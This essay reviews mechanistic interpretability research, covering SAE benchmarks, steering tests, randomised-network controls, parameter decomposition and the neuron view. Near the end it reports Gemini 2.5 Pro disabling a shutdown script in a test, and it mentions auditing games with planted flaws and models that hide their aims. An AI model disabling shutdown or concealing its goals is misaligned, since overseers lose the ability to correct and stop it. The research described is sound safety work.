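Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so he could compare the scores with the right answer. At its usual setting, the perturbation score had almost no correlation with an SAE's true quality. The bias-removal score ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 he had trained. Neither measure should be used to settle disputes, and Chanin recommends dropping both. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker without them, but those SAEs also led on three other measures.

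The most reliable measure was a newer version of the concept-recognition test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even this version was poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish the variants with confidence. Four of those seven were versions of the old measure of how well an SAE rebuilds activations. Researchers usually improve SAEs through small changes like these, so they may have adopted some changes because of noise and missed others that helped.

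Tests on artificial data have a known right answer only because they assume part of what is in dispute. Chanin's test data consist of overlapping directions, as real activations do if the superposition hypothesis is correct. Tests on these data can show which SAEs recover such directions best, but not whether a real language model's activations consist of them. The eighteenth-century test for the goodness of air had the same weakness.

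### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) looks at what a model does, which avoids the question of what the true features are. It tests methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to bring that concept into its answers. The 500 concepts for each task, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come from lists of SAE features. The paper compares SAEs with several other methods, including asking the model in the prompt, on two sizes of Gemma-2.

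Another language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the original instruction (i) and being fluent (l). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/l)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets a total of 1.5. A zero on any part makes the total zero, so a model that writes fluently about the bridge but ignores the user's question scores zero.

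Prompting steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by further training. SAEs were not competitive with either. They also did poorly at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods simply takes the average activation for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. These results undercut the hope that SAEs would offer a better way to control models than existing tools.

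Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the labels were part of the problem. Language models had written the labels for the SAE features, and a mislabelled feature steers the model towards the wrong thing. They instead matched features to tags that people had put on posts in question-and-answer forums. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others would be labelled "baseball". They then tuned the steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAEs came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

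Both sides used AxBench's scoring, which narrowed their dispute. They now agree that prompting steers better than SAEs, but how much of the SAEs' disadvantage comes from bad labels is still an open question. Jørgensen and Hansen's result may also overstate how well SAEs steer, because they screened for features likely to steer well and then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no suitable feature.

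Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers had trained the model to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants a model to mention baseball. It matters more for safety, where people may need to control or examine a model that does not do as they ask. AxBench doesn't test that situation, so we can infer little from its ranking about which method would work best there.

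### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If a scan tests 10,000 points and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem active when none are.

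*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. A newly created network has random weights and has learned nothing, so there should be no learned mechanism to find. Yet earlier studies had obtained plausible explanations of such networks with almost every popular kind of method:

- Maps of which parts of an image matter to a classifier can look sensible after researchers randomise its weights.
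- Probes can read information accurately from random networks.
- SAEs find features in them that seem interpretable.
- Searches for circuits, and tests that match a network to a proposed algorithm, can also appear to succeed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small demonstration using 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple probe could tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance, because even random weights pass on some information about the words in the input, and words like "terrible" usually indicate a negative review. But a researcher who had only the probe's accuracy might conclude that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

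The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights. Suppose a probe is 85% accurate on a trained network, where guessing would give 50%. If it also reaches 70% on the randomised copies, only the remaining 15 points are evidence that the network learned something. If the trained network beats all of 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise only one part of the network or shuffle the labels, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

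This control matters for the benchmarks too. MIB compares each search method with random circuits in a trained network, which is a different check from running the method on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that flexible methods can do well on MIB's kind of swap test even when the network does not use the proposed algorithm, so the gains from nonlinear methods in the BlackboxNLP contest are hard to interpret until someone runs those methods on randomised networks. Chanin cites a 2026 study in which random features matched trained SAEs on three kinds of test, including whether a language model could describe what a feature responds to.

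Even when an explanation passes such controls, other explanations may fit the same evidence, which is a harder problem. If two parts of a network can each do a job alone, a circuit containing either one will reproduce the behaviour, and switching off either one will change nothing. This is a practical worry because the indirect-object circuit has backup heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit about equally well, state their uncertainty, and then design interventions to distinguish between the explanations. Some researchers reply that a network carries out one real algorithm, which they are trying to find. They may be right, but they still need evidence that favours that algorithm over the others.

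The dead-salmon results show that a plausible explanation of a trained network is weak evidence by itself, because some methods produce one whether or not there is a learned mechanism to explain. Positive results in candidate-gene research were weak evidence for a similar reason. The dead-salmon results do not show that explanations of trained networks are false.

### Attempts at a common standard

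Some researchers want general standards that any interpretability method should meet. In May 2026, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, proposed three. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or change the data slightly. And it should predict how the model will behave in new situations. They rated four families of methods:

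| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and base its answer on them. The "attention" row covers explanations that show which words a model weights most. None of the four families fully met all three standards.

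These ratings are judgements, though evidence supports some of them. Lee and colleagues describe an SAE feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Chanin cites a finding that two training runs of the same SAE from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The ratings leave out circuit analysis, which produced most of the field's worked examples. Merullo and colleagues' successful repair of GPT-2 medium on the colour task is the kind of prediction the third standard requires.

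*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a single framework for evaluating claims in mechanistic interpretability, with five dimensions and a common protocol. Its 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and researchers from many universities and several companies. Fazl Barez also co-wrote the May paper, so the two papers are not independent calls for reform. The proposal shows that a sizeable group thinks the field still lacks a common standard. Whether the framework becomes that standard depends on whether groups that disagree start using it, and they have had only weeks to try.

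### Proxy tasks

Researchers can also test whether a method is useful for a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal of making future AI safe. In an auditing game, for example, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. The biased classifier in SAEBench can also serve as a proxy task if researchers have to remove its reliance on gender without using balanced data, and then test it on held-out balanced data.

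Proxy tasks can meet all three conditions for settling a dispute. Researchers who disagree about what a feature is can still agree on whether a classifier has stopped relying on gender. The people who set the task know the right answer because they created the problem. If they also test simple methods such as prompting and probes, a complicated method has to beat these to justify its complexity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that these tasks need controls and uncertainty estimates, since a method can look useful by luck.

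Success on a proxy task is evidence that a method is useful, but only indirect evidence that its explanation of the model is correct, because the method might remove a bias by damaging the classifier in a way that happens to help.

The larger danger is that researchers get better at the proxy without getting closer to the goal. This has already happened with a simpler proxy. SAE researchers spent years improving how well SAEs rebuilt activations, and SAEBench then found that this was a poor guide to other qualities. The same could happen with hidden flaws, because a flaw that researchers train into a model on purpose may leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself, and methods tuned to find planted flaws might miss the others. Barez and colleagues list the gap between proxies and real goals among the field's open problems.

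Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret, as MIB does, and by replacing tasks once methods have adapted to them. They can also check whether a method that succeeds on one task succeeds on a quite different one without further tuning. But no task on today's models can show directly that a method will work on a more capable model that behaves differently, so researchers also need reasons to expect its success to carry over.

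## What can the leading theory not explain, and do its rivals do better?

From about 2022 to 2025, the leading view of language models was that features are a network's basic units, that superposition hides them by making them share neurons, and that SAEs can recover them. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists anomalies that this view has not resolved.

Researchers had already repaired some faults in SAEs. One was shrinkage, which makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose a single feature is active, its true strength is 1, and the SAE reports a strength of f. Training then minimises

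(1 − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE outputs 0.9. Researchers responded with new designs, such as one that drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. This was normal science in Kuhn's sense, but other anomalies have lasted longer.

### What counts as a feature?

Researchers have never agreed on how to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in 2022. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat or Tuesday". It could be a property that people understand, but a network may use properties that nobody has named. Or it could be a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron, but then the answer depends on a network that may not exist. Without an agreed definition, researchers can't easily say whether a strange SAE feature is a mistake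 or a discovery.

One example is feature splitting, where a broad feature often breaks into several narrow ones as researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it split into three, one of which responded mainly to the digits in such strings.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to learn an extra entry for a common combination of features, whether or not the network treats that combination as a unit. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular arrows of length one. An SAE with an entry for each arrow represents the activation with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it adds an entry that points halfway between them, it can reconstruct the activation equally well with one feature of strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

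The same arithmetic produces feature absorption. If one arrow stands for "begins with S" and the other for the word "short", the SAE can use the combined entry for "short" and switch off its "begins with S" feature for that word. The feature then seems to detect words beginning with S, but it has exceptions that a researcher would not guess from its label.

A larger dictionary does not break features down into their smallest parts, either. In 2025 Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained one SAE on the directions in another's dictionary. The new SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries miss some features, so there may be no correct dictionary size.

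SAEs trained from different starting points can also learn different features. If SAEs recovered the network's own units, two such runs should share far more than the 30% of features that Chanin cites.

The theory also doesn't explain how features are arranged. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models place the seven days of the week around a circle. An SAE can list a separate direction for each day, but that doesn't explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. The circle is useful for clock arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. The explanation for the arrangement therefore seems to depend on what the network computes, which a list of features leaves out.

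### Lost performance and the 2025 negative results

Researchers can test how much an SAE has missed by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. They often reported the result as a percentage, where 0% is as bad as deleting the activations and 100% matches the normal loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 10.0, and the reconstruction gives 2.4. The SAE has "recovered" 95% of the loss, which sounds excellent.

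*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) used a harsher measure, the amount of training compute that would produce a model equally bad at prediction. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A study led by Leo Gao had given a similar figure for GPT-4, where inserting an SAE with 16 million features in one layer kept performance equivalent to only 10% of the original training compute. Gao basically agreed with Bushnaq, but said that researchers should also judge SAEs by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to compute is hard to do accurately and that SAEs could still be useful despite their errors.

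An explanation can be correct but incomplete, and the missing part may contain what a safety researcher is looking for, so practical tests matter.

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known negative results. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Simple probes on the raw activations did better than probes limited to a few SAE features. SAEs trained on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as one tool among others. Sharkey thinks this publication tipped the field into crisis.

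The results count against using SAEs to detect known concepts. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued later in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones. That is a fair reply, because nobody can train a probe to find a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of. It also means that a good score for detecting a chosen concept is the wrong evidence for SAEs, because their supporters need to show that SAEs find important things other methods miss.

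### What SAEs got right

SAEs and similar tools have also passed some demanding tests. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. They found features for Texas that were active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A false account of the intermediate step would probably not have predicted that wrong answer.

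Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* offers two more replies. The first is that changing the dictionary size adjusts the level of detail, so splitting need not be a fault. This would be convincing if each narrow feature fitted inside a broad one. Absorption is harder to defend this way because it makes broad features fail to activate on some cases they should cover.

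The second reply is that different models have largely the same features. This seems to conflict with the 30% figure, but the two findings come from different networks, dictionaries and ways of matching features. Perhaps SAEs reliably find some prominent features and fill the rest of the dictionary with features that vary from run to run. If so, researchers could give more weight to the features that recur, but they would still have to explain what the others are.

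### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's parts in its weights, because the weights stay the same while the activations they produce change with every input. Its supporters assume that a network needs only some of these parts for any one input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not affect an answer about algebra.

Many sets of parts add up to the same weights, so the method needs rules for choosing among them. Sharkey gives three requirements:

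- Faithful: the parts add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimal: as few parts as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on each input.
- Simple: each part involves as little computation as possible.

The first practical version treated each part as a complete set of weights for the whole network. It estimated each part's effect and kept only the most influential parts active, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes. This needed a lot of memory and careful tuning. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made the parts smaller and trained a second network to predict which of them each input needs.

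The version that first worked on a whole language model is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in April 2026. It writes each matrix of weights W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

The first part multiplies u₁ by how far the input x extends in the direction v₁ and adds the result to the output. The leftover Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so VPD can handle superposition.

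For each part and each token, the second network gives an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the part by a number between g and 1, and the model's predictions should hardly change whichever number it uses. A part with g = 1 stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on.

This is much stricter than switching off all the unimportant parts together. Suppose part A raises a word's score by 3 and part B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary test might classify both as unimportant. Removing only A lowers the score by 3, so VPD should count both as important. Because nobody can try every combination, VPD tests random ones and searches for those that do the most damage.

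The strict rule also discourages splitting. A method could replace one general mechanism with a hundred narrow copies, each strong enough to do the whole job for one input. The output is right when only the copy for that input is on. But VPD must also allow for some of the other 99 being on, which makes the output far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD room for eight times as many parts, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their dictionary entries, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

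In theory, parameter decomposition would remove other anomalies too. Sharkey defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so the mechanisms that later operate on the circle of weekdays would explain it. A mechanism could also span several layers or attention heads, and SAE researchers have struggled to describe such mechanisms consistently.

VPD provides an example of the last point. One attention head in the model looked like a standard "previous-token head", which gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one. VPD found that a pair of parts spread over several heads was responsible for this behaviour. Removing the pair's contribution greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. A researcher who studied only the most obvious head would have missed part of the mechanism.

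### How far parameter decomposition has scaled

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to about 28 million of the 67 million parameters in a four-layer model. It found nearly 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 important for each token. With all the parts on and only Δ missing, the model performed as well as it had after 82% of its training. That figure fell to 27% with random partial removals, and to between 8% and 12%, depending on the cutoff, with only the important parts on. This compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, since VPD replaced weights throughout the network and the SAE replaced only one layer, but the comparison is rough because the models are so different. Performing only as well as the model did after 8% of its training is still a large loss.

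VPD also achieved a better tradeoff than transcoders between the number of active parts and the loss. Much of this advantage came from training VPD to preserve the model's final predictions, whereas the transcoders were trained to reproduce individual layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the training goals, VPD no longer led on every measure, though it did better on goals it had not been trained on.

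A more serious weakness appeared when Bushnaq and colleagues searched harder for damaging combinations of parts that VPD labels unimportant. Their measure of the change in predictions, which is zero when nothing changes, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320. So some of these parts can matter a great deal together. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is not the right goal, because a thorough search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in unused parts. They do not know how much robustness is enough, but they think VPD should have more than it has.

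Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing what one of its parts adds. That part responds to the first character of emoticons, and they changed it so that the model favoured surprised faces such as ":o". The edit worked, but further training on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. The researchers say that they picked an unusually convenient example.

The team's forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In September 2026, an outside paper, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), tested VPD on one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model about thirty times larger. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai showed a language model four pieces of text that activated a part and one that activated a different part, then asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's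 parts scored 20%, the same as guessing. Their own method, ASPD, scored 62%, and it also worked on a matrix from the eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

Cao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune VPD than its inventors did. Still, they identify a plausible cause. VPD evaluates a part mainly by its effect on the model's final predictions, and in a deep network many layers separate the two. ASPD instead trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output, and it pairs each part with a feature of the activations, much like an SAE feature, that determines when the part is on.

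ASPD gains scale by giving up some of the appeal of parameter decomposition. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirements on the sum of the weights and on independent removals because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. But those requirements were the reason to expect that the method wouldn't split features or miss mechanisms. Cao and colleagues take it as a good sign that ASPD's parts overlap very little in the tokens that activate them, but features split into narrow fragments would also overlap very little.

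By late 2026, researchers had decomposed one small language model almost completely and single matrices from much larger models. VPD's best evidence on splitting comes from models far smaller than the ones people use, and the method that worked on larger models resembles an SAE.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The second rival view is older than SAEs. It holds that neurons are good units after all and that researchers abandoned them too soon.

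The early evidence against neurons as interpretable units in language models looked strong. Bricken and colleagues had people score neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. Another 2023 project used GPT-4 to write explanations of GPT-2's neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

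Cammarata, who started the GPT-4 project, now thinks the tools were largely to blame. For example, they used only the text before a token. One neuron responded to stories about the *Titanic* and to other text that seemed unrelated. In that other text, the next word was often "boat", which the tool could not take into account.

Neurons in newer models also need to be counted differently, because they multiply two sums together and so can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Cammarata treats these two poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

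He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Superposition would predict arbitrary combinations, whereas Cammarata's account is that each new function develops from an earlier one. He reinterprets the car circuit in an image classifier in the same way.

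The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. The *Titanic* neuron's weak activations include other voyages and steam engines, which a strict judge could count as separate jobs. Cammarata says this himself and asks readers to treat the number as a rough guide. That is the best way to treat it, because he published it as an informal estimate and a broad enough label can cover almost any set of activations.

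### Testing neurons in language models

Other work gives the neuron view firmer support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and traced circuits directly through neurons. This fits with the MIB benchmark, where SAE features were generally no better than neurons.

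In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small networks, called experts. For each token, the team kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

That rise may be more serious than it sounds. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, a 4.8% rise in loss returned performance to its level after 27% of training. We can't convert the Qwen model's figure in the same way, but a small percentage change in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability, as it did for SAEs.

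Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be strongly active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activity token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the predictions in its place, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.
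- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, since even a vague description such as "sports reports" separates most sports reports from random text. The second is more impressive because the description stands in for the neuron. But it covers strong activations, and the neuron's weaker activity is harder to describe. The third shows that descriptions can predict responses to new text, which was missing from the broad labels for neurons in image models.

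### What makes a neuron active, and what it adds

A neuron can look messy or clean depending on which side of it a researcher studies. In a transformer, every layer adds its results to a shared list of numbers for each token, and later layers use the total. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron contributes

contribution = a × w

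Here a is the neuron's activation, which changes with the text, and w is a fixed vector. Researchers usually study a neuron by collecting texts for which its activation is large. They can also examine how w affects the model's predictions.

The inputs that activate a neuron and its effect on the output can suggest quite different interpretations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely answer, because the program is called John the Ripper. Judged only by the topics of the questions, which are unrelated, the neuron seems polysemantic. An automated description of what activated it did not mention the name.

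In a research programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's contribution would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers. Changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons are mostly related to the fact.

The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it concerns concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, so a neuron could still play different roles on different occasions. The figure also depends on the J-lens, the tool that translates contributions into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy data can corrupt the J-lens and that some of the words it gives are spurious. They have built an improved version, and repeating the count with it would be useful.

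Knowing what a neuron contributes is only half of an explanation, even when the contribution is clean. Someone who knows that a neuron adds "John" can say what will happen when it is active, but needs to know what activates it to predict when that will be. The *contribution* view makes finding what activates a neuron look less hopeless, because texts that share no topic may share an answer, but it does not identify the activating texts by itself. Shone and Dunlap have begun to use both what activates neurons and what they contribute in safety work.

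### Objections to the neuron view

A network can have clean neurons and still be too large to understand. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%, the same rise that Tigges and colleagues found. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. The number also rises in three other families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

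The model that Tigges and colleagues studied may also be a favourable case. Their procedure left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this happens in the Qwen model.

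These measurements are consistent with the claim that individual neurons have one main job, but they make it less useful. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, so people would need AI agents to read them or some way to group neurons into larger units. Grouping them would again raise the question of which units are the right ones.

The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers want interpretability for unexpected behaviour, so they should test neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Neurons that look clean in ordinary text may behave differently in these cases. The post sensibly suggests that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

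Older evidence from vision also favours units other than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the directions in which AlexNet's activations vary most gave fuller and clearer explanations than its individual neurons. This may be weak evidence about current models, because Cammarata's retrained image classifier suggests that later designs have cleaner neurons.

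### A crisis or rival schools?

Sharkey's description of a crisis fits SAE research well. The anomalies of SAEs are widely known, researchers have patched the method in many ways, and they are arguing again about what a feature is. In Kuhn's account, though, a crisis happens to a framework that most of a field has accepted. SAEs dominated for only about two years, and some researchers studied neurons throughout. Others worked out the indirect-object circuit from attention heads before SAEs became popular. The neuron view is partly a return to the approach of 2020, so it is hard to describe as the new paradigm that ends a crisis.

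The dispute looks more like one between rival schools that never fully merged. They disagree about what a network's basic objects are, as the early electricians disagreed about electricity. SAE researchers choose directions in the activations, parameter decomposition researchers choose pieces of the weights, and the third group chooses neurons. They also disagree about superposition, which VPD's designers allow for but Cammarata thinks is the wrong explanation for most of the neurons that made it popular.

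These schools are unusually close. One company, Goodfire, published both VPD and the main case for neurons within seven months. Cao and colleagues used parameter decomposition to re-examine the indirect-object circuit and found parts that match its known steps. They also point out that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of their method. Because researchers in these schools share worked examples and can translate between their theories, they have a better chance of settling their dispute than Franklin and Nollet had.

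No rival has yet succeeded where SAEs failed. VPD avoids splitting in a small model, but no one has shown that it can explain a large one. Using neurons as the units requires no second network and avoids the variation between SAE training runs, but a large model uses a great many neurons at once. A fair comparison would apply all three approaches to the same model and have each team predict in advance how a particular edit will change the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts.

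## Do researchers agree on the aim, and do they form one community?

Researchers who disagree about a network's basic units can still work towards the same goal. For years, many of them wanted to understand networks completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Chris Olah's early research programme as an attempt to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". Two of the best-known teams have since made this goal a lower priority, Google DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026, but other researchers still defend it.

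### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that their team no longer aims for near-complete reverse engineering. It now picks problems that people need to solve to make advanced AI go well, and uses whatever methods work. They think this approach serves the underlying goal better.

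A typical project starts from a real goal, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. The researchers find a proxy task on a current model and try the simplest methods first. They can also follow their curiosity for a limited time, often two weeks, and then check whether what they learned predicts or improves anything measurable.

The team carried out one of its investigations without studying the model's circuits or activations. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and concluded that it was simply confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added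 to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

Nanda and colleagues sort research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding. Their team used to concentrate on work that does both, but now also takes on work that does only one.

| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Tracing a circuit | Steering a model; probes that catch misuse |
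| Does not use them | Reading the chain of thought | Most machine learning |

The change was partly a response to the team's disappointing results with SAEs, which had contradicted its predictions. Nanda and colleagues now think that a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They attribute interpretability's successes to the legible part and see little progress on the rest. If they are right, researchers can get useful partial explanations long before a complete one, which they may never get.

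The new approach also gives less weight to the field's shared worked examples. The team thinks toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 small differ too much from leading models to be a good default, and wants a convincing reason for any project that uses them. The indirect-object circuit and the explanation of clock arithmetic both come from such models. A newcomer who takes this advice might still learn from these examples but would be less likely to extend them.

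Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to continue reverse engineering, as one approach among many. They disagree among themselves about how much of the field should do basic research.

### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He expects future AI to be very different from today's models. He argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning when models change, while someone who knows why it works can better predict which changes would break it. Nanda and colleagues worry less about this because they expect the first truly dangerous systems to look broadly like current language models. Much of the dispute depends on which expectation is right, and experiments on today's models cannot settle that.

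Gao also thinks that understanding makes it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, a model with good aims and one that behaves well only to avoid suspicion may give identical answers. He compares experiments on behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment reveals a little and the overall picture can mislead. A proper debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once.

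Gao proposes two kinds of test for progress towards full understanding, in response to a common complaint that nobody can measure it. Researchers can replace a network's activations with ones predicted from written explanations, then check whether the network still performs as well. They can also check whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time.

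This gives the field a direction, but a researcher who adopts a stricter test will get results that look worse than older ones. Gao proposes that the field reward rigour more. The field has made some progress since then, including Tigges and colleagues' token-by-token test of neuron descriptions.

Gao's other evidence comes from training new language models with very few connections. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In the new models, about six channels and neurons can account for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team built simpler models instead of explaining an existing one. Randomly chosen parts of these models are also much harder to interpret than the parts in the published circuits. He hopes that researchers can first build an interpretable equivalent of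 GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and then use what they learn to build an interpretable GPT-2.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that "full understanding" is achievable. No person can hold every detail of a large model in mind. Given enough time, perhaps someone could answer any particular question about the model, but a reliable answer still requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would make it wrong. A more modest aim is to give answers that are usually right, but this is also hard because networks contain backup heads and heads that push against the correct answer. It is also not obvious how this aim differs from the pragmatic one.

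This is a strong objection to complete understanding, but it also explains why people want it. Researchers need only one example to show that a model sometimes does something dangerous, but to show that it never does, they have to account for everything that could produce the behaviour. A partial explanation may therefore be enough to justify concern about a model but not enough to justify trusting it.

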